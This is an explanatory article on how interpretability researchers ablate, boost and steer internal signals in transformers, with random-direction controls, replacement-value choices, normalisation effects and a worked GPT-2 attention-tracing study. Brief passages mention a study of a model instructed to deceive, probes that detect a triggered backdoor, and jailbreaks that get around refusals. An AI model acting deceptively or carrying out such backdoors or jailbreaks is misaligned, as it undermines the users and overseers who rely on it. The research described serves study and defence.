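# Ablating and boosting internal signals in transformers, and testing the effect against random directions

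## What is an internal signal, and what does it mean to say that it matters?

Ablation and boosting are two ways of editing the internal activity of a neural network while it runs. A researcher ablates a pattern by removing it from the numbers the network has just computed, or boosts it by adding more of it. The rest of the computation then continues as usual, and a change in the output is evidence that the pattern took part in producing it. Since almost any disturbance shifts a network's output a little, careful researchers also make the same edit with randomly chosen patterns and compare the results. These techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

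### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in this research, splits the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into fourteen tokens. It then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

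Between input and output the model keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each of the model's twelve layers makes two additions to it, one from an attention module and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). After layer ℓ the vector is therefore a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

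Here h_0 is the initial encoding, and a_k and m_k are the attention and MLP outputs of layer k. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each component uses it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from it by a linear map and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

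Attention heads carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of that token and of every earlier one, divides by the square root of 64, and applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the information comes from. The head averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix turns the average back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream of the token that supplied the query. The values and the output matrix determine what information is passed on.

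An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. It maps the vector to a longer one, typically four times the length, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

The 768 individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space without changing the model's behaviour, as long as one also rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length one in the space of activations. Activations are the vectors that a model computes on its way to an output. Several directions together span a subspace.

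Projection finds the part of an activation that lies along a direction. In a residual stream with only two entries, an activation might be h = (7, 1) and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of h along u is their dot product, 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5. The projection of h onto u is this strength times the direction, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3), whose dot product with u is zero, so the remainder has no component along u. The same method works for a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of h is Ph, where P = UUᵀ.

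A signal here is the part of an activation that lies in a small subspace that a later component is thought to read. A 768-dimensional activation has room for many such signals, because an attention head with 64-dimensional queries and keys responds to only a small part of it, and different components can write to different parts. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) isolated signals between attention heads in GPT-2 small that typically occupied fewer than twenty dimensions.

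The idea that concepts correspond to directions is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and cites many counterexamples, including features that lie on curved surfaces.

### Why decoding is not enough

The usual way to find a candidate direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector. The researcher fits W and b to labelled examples, and g converts Wh + b into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is decodable, which means the activations contain enough information to recover it.

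Barez and colleagues explain that a probe's success at predicting a property does not show that the model uses the property. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with it, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and a very flexible probe can fit noise. Even if the information is there, it may be a leftover that no later layer reads, because the probe's weights come from the researcher's training and nothing guarantees that any component of the model has similar ones.

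Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on a task where the right answer is known exactly. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the most recently opened bracket must be closed first. Nesting depth, the number of brackets still open, was easy to decode, with a linear probe explaining 71 to 89% of its variance in four harder versions of the task. Yet removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on brackets whose partner was far away. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner reduced that accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a randomly chosen link.

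"Decodable but unused" is too strong a reading of the same experiment. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys instead of the residual stream, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 or more. Removal from the residual stream may have done so little because they had fitted their probes to the output of the last block, after the attention step that finds the matching bracket. So a finding that information matters, or doesn't, applies to a particular place in the computation.

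The gap between decoding and use also appears in a model people might deploy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, as it judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They broke down its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

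Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The first figure is not very impressive, since Tiwari and colleagues had selected those features partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative. It is above the random level, so the probe's features have some effect on the answers, but removing them disturbed the probe's reading far more than the model's behaviour.

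The gap between how well a signal can be decoded and how much it affects the output varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions it decoded influenced word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B, where decoding still worked reasonably well.

Researchers made the same mistake with attention weights some years earlier. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that they first assumed that the tokens with the highest weights drove a decision. Later experiments found that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions and that removing highly weighted tokens often changed little, so researchers moved from looking at attention heads to switching them off.

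Probes are still useful. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can rely on a correlation, and Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect, with near-perfect separation, when a model's planted backdoor has been triggered. For a claim about mechanism, a probe provides a hypothesis to test.

### Changing the signal

Researchers test whether an internal signal matters by intervening on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between asking whether A correlates with B and asking whether changing A changes B. In the paper's worked example, an activation h predicts whether a chat model will refuse a request, so p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). This association doesn't show that h causes the refusal. An earlier layer may have encoded something else about the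 request that causes both h and the refusal, while h itself has no effect on the refusal.

Pearl's do-notation distinguishes setting an activation from observing it. The expression do(h := h̃) means that the experimenter sets the activation h to a chosen value h̃, whatever the earlier layers computed, and lets the rest of the model run from there. If p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) differs from the model's ordinary refusal rate, then changing h has changed the behaviour, and a common upstream cause cannot explain the result.

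A signal matters for a behaviour if changing the signal alone changes the behaviour. Later activations will change too, so "alone" is meant in the sense given by *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), where an intervention fixes the values of the chosen variables and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. Any downstream changes are consequences of the edit and part of what the experiment measures.

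Most of the experiments in this field shift an activation by some vector Δ and do not replace it outright. If F(X) is a numerical measure of the behaviour on input X, the effect of the edit is

F(X | do(h ← h + Δ)) − F(X)

Franco and Crovella write their effects in this form. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses the same form with slightly different symbols. It adds the condition that a set of features counts as specific only if matched random edits, or edits to excluded features, fail to produce the same effect.

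According to Joshi and colleagues, an effect of this kind shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that one has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). A null result doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the signal, because a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, may have preserved the behaviour.

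### The Mary and John task

Computing an effect requires a behaviour that can be measured as a number. Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with sentences like the one about Mary and John above. The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the other.

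The task suits controlled experiments because the answer is a single token and the researcher can swap names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues have also documented its mechanism, tracing the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these, the name mover heads, copy a name to the end of the sentence. Others, the S-inhibition heads, write to the residual stream of the last token, which changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they give less weight to "John". The S-inhibition heads' output, which the name mover heads read, is a signal in the sense defined earlier.

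The standard measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a software library, runs GPT-2 small on a close variant of the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35:

18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about e^2.74 ≈ 15 times as likely as "John". This matches the notebook's probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%.

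The probability of "Mary" also depends on things unrelated to the choice between the two names. In this example "the" has a probability of 4.67%, and an edit that made "the" more likely would lower the probability of "Mary" even if the model handled names exactly as before. The logit difference largely removes this effect, and any constant added to all logits cancels. It does not remove a general bias towards one name. GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit, so the notebook runs every sentence twice with the names' roles exchanged.

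Over the notebook's eight prompts, the difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77, with a mean of 3.55. Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, with the right name scoring higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so a success rate on this task is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the scoring rule.

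### Four kinds of edit

Each basic edit adds a vector Δ to the activation h, and the edits differ only in Δ. Ph denotes the projection of h onto the signal's subspace.

- **Ablation** removes the signal, or replaces it with an uninformative value, during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output); in the simplest case Δ = −Ph.
- **Boosting** adds a further copy of a signal that is already present in the activation, so Δ = Ph.
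- **Steering** adds a fixed vector v to the activation whether or not the signal was present, so Δ = v.
- A **random control** makes the same edit with randomly chosen directions or components in place of the signal.

Boosting and steering are easy to confuse because both add a vector to the activation, and on some inputs they give the same result. In the two-dimensional example, the activation (7, 1) has the projection (3, 4), so boosting it and steering it with the fixed vector (3, 4) both give (10, 5). The activation (4, −3) has no component along u, so boosting leaves it unchanged, while steering moves it to (7, 1) and adds a signal that the model had not produced. In (−3, −4), the signal is present with a negative sign. Boosting doubles it, giving (−6, −8), while steering cancels it, giving (0, 0). Boosting therefore tests a signal that the model computed for that prompt, whereas steering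 can change the output through a vector that the model would never have produced there.

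## How is a signal removed or amplified inside a running model?

### One formula for both edits

Ablation and boosting both multiply a signal by a number. If x is the activation and s is the signal within it, the edited activation is

x′ = x + (a − 1)s

The activation x consists of the signal s and a remainder, x − s. The edit multiplies the signal by a and leaves the remainder unchanged. Setting a = 0 ablates the signal, a = 1 changes nothing, and a = 2 boosts the signal. Values between 0 and 1 weaken it, and negative values reverse its sign.

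If the activation is x = (5, 2, 0) and the direction is u = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has length one, their dot product is 5/3 + 4/3 + 0 = 3. The signal is therefore s = 3u = (1, 2, 2), and the remainder is x − s = (4, 0, −2). Ablation leaves only the remainder. Halving the signal gives (4.5, 1, −1), and boosting it by a factor of two gives (6, 4, 2). Ablation changes the third entry of x from 0 to −2 because it removes the signal's 2, which had been cancelling the remainder's −2.

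Steering with the fixed vector (1, 2, 2) gives the same result as boosting here, but not on a token where the signal is a tenth as strong, such as (4.1, 0.2, −1.8). On that token, boosting raises the strength along u from 0.3 to 0.6, while steering raises it to 3.3, eleven times the original. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) favors scaling because activations differ in size from one input to the next, and a constant vector does not adjust for the difference.

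Subtracting a fixed vector is not ablation either. On the weak token, it would change the strength from 0.3 to −2.7, reversing the signal and making it much larger. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes attempts to change the tense or aspect of generated text. Subtracting the whole vector for the original tense often made steering less successful, by 4% on average in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 12.5% in a Qwen model. Subtracting only the projection mostly avoided the loss.

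The formula also depends on what counts as s. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes scaling as multiplying a whole object, such as a head's output or a neuron's activation, by one number. That changes everything the object carries. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) notes that such scaling changes only a vector's length and sign, while adding a vector can also change its direction. Boosting one signal inside a larger activation does change the whole activation's direction, since (5, 2, 0) and (6, 4, 2) point in different directions.

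Franco and Crovella define s more narrowly, as the projection of one upstream head's output rather than of the whole residual stream. Their ablation therefore removes only that head's contribution to the subspace. When a random direction replaces u, s is usually much shorter, so the same value of a makes a smaller edit.

### What to put in the signal's place

Setting a = 0 puts zero where the signal was. More generally, a researcher can subtract s and add a replacement s̃:

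x′ = x − s + s̃

The usual replacements answer different questions, and each can take the model outside its normal range in its own way.

| Replacement | Question | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What does the model do without this signal? | The signal may never be near zero in normal use |
| Mean over a dataset | What does the model do if the signal no longer varies between these inputs? | The average of several common values may itself never occur |
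| Value from another input | What does the model do if this part responds to a different input? | The value is normal, but it may conflict with the rest of the activation |
| Optimised constant | How well can the model do with the signal fixed? | Nothing keeps the constant within the normal range |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state. Suppose that the strength along u lies between 2 and 3 on almost all text, with a mean of 2.4, so that zero is far outside the usual range. Mean ablation would set the strength to 2.4 and turn the example activation into (4.8, 1.6, −0.4), which is much closer to what later layers normally receive.

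Mean ablation also removes less than zero ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that it deletes the information that varies across a set of inputs and keeps what is constant. Every sentence in the Mary and John task should end with a name, so zero ablation can reveal the parts that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences tests only how the model chooses between the two names.

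Miller and colleagues show how the choice of replacement changes the result, using a tiny transformer compiled from known code so that its true mechanism was certain. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its internal connections gives an attention head the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its signal is replaced with the signal from another input, because the positions stay intact, but it turns out to be essential when the signal is replaced with zero, which removes them. Both results are correct, but the researcher must decide whether working out positions is part of the task before using either to identify the mechanism.

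When a signal has two common values, its mean may be a value it never takes. For example, if the strength is 3 for sentences in which the first name is the answer and −3 for the others, the mean is zero, which no sentence produces. Pochinkov (2024) proposed "peak ablation", which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input, which guarantees that the component can produce it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives this as a reason for using such replacements. The other input may be random, or it may closely match the original, such as the same sentence with different names, in which case the method is called counterfactual ablation. Even then, the edited activation mixes values from two sentences, and *Addressing divergent representations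 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations, which can be harmless or harmful.

The choice of ablation method can change a result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits, the sets of components thought to perform a task, work better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. Under resample ablation, they did slightly better in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under mean ablation, no model showed a significant advantage, and under zero ablation, the advantage reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the small advantage came from the resampled values rather than real specialisation.

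*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, found that mean ablation barely distinguished two groups of attention heads. Removing either group this way reduced benchmark performance from about 60 to about 50. The study used zero ablation for its main analysis and described it as a test of sensitivity to removal rather than the only correct method. That description is reasonable, but choosing the method that separates the groups also makes a difference between them easier to find.

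The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), from the same project as Pochinkov's proposal, found no significant difference between zero, mean and peak ablation in a vision transformer. The loss in performance depended almost entirely on which neurons were removed.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed calculating which replacement to use. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" happens when the replacement adds misleading information, so later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needed the component.

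Their method replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin over c of E[L(M(X with the component set to c), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, L measures how far the edited prediction is from M(X), and E averages over the inputs for a task. The constant a* is a replacement value, unrelated to the multiplier a above. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

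No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. Taking a value from a random other input amounts to choosing a constant at random, and the average damage over those choices cannot be lower than the damage from the best one.

On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component caused 11.1% of the damage that zero ablation caused, 17.7% of the damage from resample ablation and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. Li and Janson infer that most of what the older methods had measured was spoofing. The size of these figures is informative, though the method guarantees that they fall below 100%. The ranking of components is also informative. It correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590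 for zero ablation.

The choice of replacement value also affected how much of the model a task seemed to need. Li and Janson kept only 1,000 connections and ablated the rest. With the best circuit for each method, optimal ablation did 32% less damage than counterfactual ablation and 62% less than mean ablation.

They also applied the method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. They erased the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored parts of the original computation. When they erased the subject with an optimised constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer. When they used random noise, the older method, the best window of five layers recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which probably have little to do with the fact,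 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The optimised constant therefore showed more precisely where the fact entered the computation.

Later work has not made optimal ablation the standard. Mueller and colleagues used a fast search method to find circuits with different kinds of ablation. They scored each circuit by how far its behaviour departed from the full model's, so zero is best. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, the circuit found with counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for mean ablation, 0.30 for optimal ablation and 0.75 for random circuits.

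This comparison favours counterfactual ablation, because Mueller and colleagues also used it to evaluate the finished circuits. They also computed the optimal constants with a procedure that takes less computation than Li and Janson's. Still, mean ablation did about as well as the optimised constants with far less work, and they report that optimal ablation takes too long to run as models grow. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation among the alternatives to zero ablation but checks its own results with mean ablation.

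### Where to make the edit

An attention layer offers two places to remove a head, and only one of them is straightforward. In GPT-2 small the layer joins the heads' outputs, 64 numbers each, into a vector of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix. That is the same as multiplying each head's 64 numbers by its own block of the matrix and adding up the results:

output = z_1 W_1 + z_2 W_2 + … + z_12 W_12

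*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses this sum to explain why setting z_h to zero before the multiplication removes only head h. Setting a single entry of z_h to zero likewise removes one smaller term.

After the multiplication, each of the 768 output numbers contains contributions from all twelve heads. Zeroing 64 of them removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of head h's in place. This mistake is easy to make in GPT-2 small because the vector has 768 entries both before and after the multiplication, so code that zeroes the wrong slice runs without an error. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports finding this mistake in existing code. Removing head h after the multiplication requires subtracting the whole vector z_h W_h.

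Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Editing a shared key or value affects every head in the group, so here too, removing a single head requires editing that head's own output.

The next choice is how many later components receive the edited value. Changing a head's output affects every later component that uses it, which Miller and colleagues call ablating a node. When they ablate an edge, only one chosen component receives the edited value. Franco and Crovella made both kinds of edit, calling the first global and the second local.

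Edits also differ in which tokens they change. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) add the same steering vector at every position in the prompt, while other researchers change only the last token. In the Mary and John task, the S-inhibition heads write to the last token, so an edit only at other positions would miss their signal. An edit at every position would also disturb unrelated computations.

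Miller and colleagues tested how much the choice of ablation method matters by ablating everything outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described and measuring how much of the logit difference remained. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation and treating each token position separately. Ablating the other components at every position consistently gave lower percentages than treating positions separately, and some combinations of choices gave results above 100% or below zero.

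Ablating a signal at one layer can fail because a later layer writes it again. Researchers can address this by repeating the projection at every layer. The repetition does no harm in itself, since removing a component that is already gone changes nothing. Repeated boosts, however, compound. If a researcher doubled a signal in the residual stream after each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a signal present before the first edit would grow to 2¹² = 4,096 times its size unless the model cancelled it.

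Scaling what each component writes to the residual stream, instead of the accumulated stream, avoids scaling the same contribution repeatedly. If a matrix W writes to the stream, replacing it with W + (a − 1)uuᵀW multiplies its contribution along the unit vector u by a. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built such an edit into five chat models, using a direction associated with brief answers. Doubling the contributions along this direction in all layers still produced degenerate text in early tests. With a separately tuned strength for each layer, the average answer shrank from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The method does not work for a fixed steering vector, because that vector is not proportional to anything the matrix computes.

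Steering vectors also need a different strength at each layer. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* reports that the best strength tended to increase with depth, because the activations themselves became longer and the tense signal grew with them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by measuring the strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

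h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering direction with length one. A value of 0.1 then adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation, whatever the layer or model. Boosting adjusts to the layer without this correction, because it adds a multiple of the signal already there.

### Layer normalisation changes the size of the edit

The normalisation step before each attention and MLP layer rescales the edit along with the rest of the activation. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another. Franco and Crovella explain that every operation except the division can be absorbed into neighbouring weights without changing what the model computes. The division cannot be absorbed because the divisor depends on the activation, but it changes only the vector's length,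 not its direction.

The division makes the effect of an edit depend on everything else in the activation. The example vector shows this under RMSNorm, a simpler variant that is common in newer models and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The table leaves out the learned multiplication.

| a | Edited vector | Signal strength before | Signal strength after | Length of remainder after |
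|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0, −2) | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | (5, 2, 0) | 3 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| 2 | (6, 4, 2) | 6 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| 3 | (7, 6, 4) | 9 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| 10 | (14, 20, 18) | 30 | 1.71 | 0.26 |

Ablating a signal and doubling it change the residual stream by equal and opposite amounts, but normalisation makes their effects on the next layer unequal. Ablation removes the signal completely, and normalisation then makes the remainder 20% larger. When the signal is doubled, the next layer receives a signal only 44% stronger and a remainder 28% weaker.

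In this example the signal makes up much of the activation. The distortion is far smaller when the signal is a small part of the activation, as in Franco and Crovella's experiments, where an edit typically changed the activation's length by less than 1%.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that ablating a whole attention head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the normalisation step amplifies what is left, including other contributions to the right answer. When they held every later component at its original output and let only the normalisation factor change, that change restored a significant part of the lost logit difference. An ablation can therefore understate a head's contribution even if no other head compensates for its removal.

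*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures the error in a common shortcut for estimating a head's direct contribution to the logits. The shortcut keeps the normalisation factor from the unedited run, whereas the exact method subtracts the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the factor. In the original model, the shortcut's error averaged 49% of the true effect across heads (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%). In versions of the model without layer normalisation, the two methods agreed exactly.

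Normalisation limits what a stronger steering edit can achieve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength of a vector added at every position grows without limit, the model's logits approach values that depend only on the vector, not on the prompt. At a strength of 200, vectors for "joy" made words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" highly probable whatever the context. At lower strengths, many words became more likely up to a point and then less likely, so a weak effect from a strong edit doesn't show that the direction is unimportant. The last row of the table shows a boosted signal dominating in the same way, with almost none of the remainder left.

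A researcher can avoid some of these effects by editing after the normalisation step. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked worse than those at neighbouring layers. Inserting the vector just after the next layer's normalisation largely restored performance. Franco and Crovella also make their local edits after normalisation, and they first centre and rescale the signal so that its size matches that of the vector they are changing.

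Researchers can also hold the normalisation factor at its original value while they change the signal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) does this when it uses gradients to estimate the importance of components, because a factor that responds to the edit hides part of each component's contribution. Freezing the factor isolates what the signal itself adds, but measuring what the model would actually output without the signal requires letting the factor change.

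## What happened when signals between attention heads were ablated and boosted in GPT-2?

In 2024, Franco and Crovella studied which parts of the residual stream carry signals from one attention head to another in GPT-2 small. Most heads write at least a little into the spaces from which a later head computes its queries and keys, so a list of every head that contributes when a later head attends strongly to a token would include almost every earlier head. Franco and Crovella therefore looked for the few contributions that account for the later head's attention. They tested each one by removing it, adding it a second time, and making both edits with random directions.

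### Splitting an attention score into 64 terms

Let x_i be the vector of the destination token, which receives information, and x_j that of the source token, which may supply it. If W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and b_Q and b_K the constants it adds to each query and key, the raw attention score is

score(i, j) = (x_iᵀW_Q + b_Qᵀ)(x_jᵀW_K + b_Kᵀ)ᵀ

Without the constants, this simplifies to x_iᵀ(W_Q W_Kᵀ)x_j. Such an expression is called bilinear because it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed, so doubling either token's vector doubles the score. To fit the constants into the same form, Franco and Crovella extend each vector with one more entry, equal to 1. Writing x̃ for the extended vector gives

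score(i, j) = x̃_iᵀ Ω x̃_j

Ω is a 769 × 769 matrix built from the head's weights and constants. Its rank is at most 64, because queries and keys have only 64 entries. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for breaking up a matrix, therefore expresses it as a sum of 64 simple pieces:

Ω = σ_0 u_0 v_0ᵀ + σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_63 u_63 v_63ᵀ

The vectors u_k all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v_k. Each σ_k is a number that is never negative. Putting this sum into the previous formula splits the score into 64 terms:

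score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x̃_i)(v_k · x̃_j)

Each term multiplies σ_k by the destination token's strength along u_k and the source token's strength along v_k. If these values are 2, 3 and 4, the term adds 24 to the score. The term adds nothing if either strength is zero, and it lowers the score if the two strengths have opposite signs.

Franco and Crovella hypothesised that when a head has to detect particular features in two tokens, a few of these terms contribute most of the score. If so, the directions in those terms would show which part of each token's vector the head was using.

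### Separating signal from noise

For a typical pair of tokens, a few terms are large and positive, and many are smaller and can be positive or negative. Franco and Crovella define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. To find it, they start with all the negative terms and add positive terms, smallest first, as long as the total stays at or below zero. The remaining terms are the signal.

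Suppose a score has eight terms: 10, 8, 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. They add up to 17. The negative terms sum to −7, and adding 1, 2 and 3 brings the total to −1. Adding 8 would make the total positive, so those six terms are the noise, and the 10 and the 8 are the signal. The signal sums to 18, slightly more than the whole score. The signal can never sum to less than the whole score, because the noise never sums to more than zero.

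The rule runs separately for every prompt and pair of tokens, so the directions can change with the input. Franco and Crovella found that the signal typically had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. Head (8, 6), which is head 6 in layer 8 counting both from zero, is an S-inhibition head in the Mary and John task. It consistently used about six terms. In one example its score was 28.1, which gave the source token an attention weight of about 0.83.

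The number of terms other heads used also fitted their functions. Head (4, 11), which attends to the previous token, relied mainly on one term. Head (3, 0), which detects repeated tokens, used a broad set, as expected if it has to compare most of the content of two tokens.

The large terms were not simply those with the largest σ_k, so the sparsity comes from how the tokens' vectors line up with the directions, and Ω does not have to be close to a smaller matrix. Franco and Crovella found similarly small sets of terms beyond the sentences about Mary and John, on the opening 21 tokens of 256 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The example heads also used small sets of terms when they were not attending strongly to a token, but the terms were completely different.

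The rule is a heuristic, and Franco and Crovella say it may include too many terms in the signal. It also assigns every negative term to the noise, even though they observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token. The edits that follow therefore test only the part of the communication that draws attention towards a token.

### Finding the head that wrote the signal

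The reading head determines the signal directions, but earlier components added the content along them. If o is the vector that an earlier head added to the destination token, and P projects onto the signal's u_k directions, then Po is that head's part of the signal. For a vector added to the source token, P projects onto the v_k directions instead. Franco and Crovella drop the extra 769th entry after projecting, so the result matches the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

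They estimated how much each earlier head contributed with a weighted sum,

contribution = Σ_k √σ_k (u_k · o)

taken over the signal terms. The square root divides the effect of σ_k equally between the two tokens. They kept the smallest group of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the total, then repeated the procedure for each of those heads, working back towards the first layer. Each resulting connection is an edge in a graph.

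The tracing covered only heads that put more than half their attention on one token. It also excluded attention to the first token of the prompt, where heads tend to attend when there is no useful information to move. The graph contains only attention heads, so it omits the signals that MLP layers write.

The 256 prompts for the Mary and John task were sentences of 14 to 20 tokens, built from 106 names and 15 templates. The trace started from three name mover heads, (9, 6), (9, 9) and (10, 0), and found 21 heads linked by edges that occurred in more than 170 of the prompts. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 16 heads that a trace from this starting point could reach, and 11 of them were among the 21, giving a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.52.

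The ten other heads could be real parts of the mechanism that the earlier study missed, or they could be mistakes. Overlap with a known circuit can't distinguish the two, which is one reason to intervene. For example, head (2, 8), which attends to the verb, was not in the earlier circuit, but ablating its outgoing edges affected the model's performance.

### Four edits on each edge

For every edge they tested, Franco and Crovella defined the edit as the earlier head's signal, Δ = Po. They then compared four versions:

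| | Signal directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Subtract Δ | Subtract Δ_random |
| Boosting | Add Δ | Add Δ_random |

If the edge helps the model in the expected way, subtracting Δ should lower the logit difference, adding it should raise it, and both random edits should change it much less.

Each version can be global, affecting every later component, or local, affecting only the reading head. A global ablation of the edge from head (8, 6) to head (9, 9) also removes whatever head (10, 0) would have read along the same directions, while a local ablation leaves (10, 0) with its usual input. The two can therefore give different results that are both correct.

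### What the random edits control for

To make Δ_random, Franco and Crovella randomly chose as many singular vectors of the same reading head as the signal contained, all from outside the signal. If the signal occupied six of the head's 64 directions, the control used six of the other 58.

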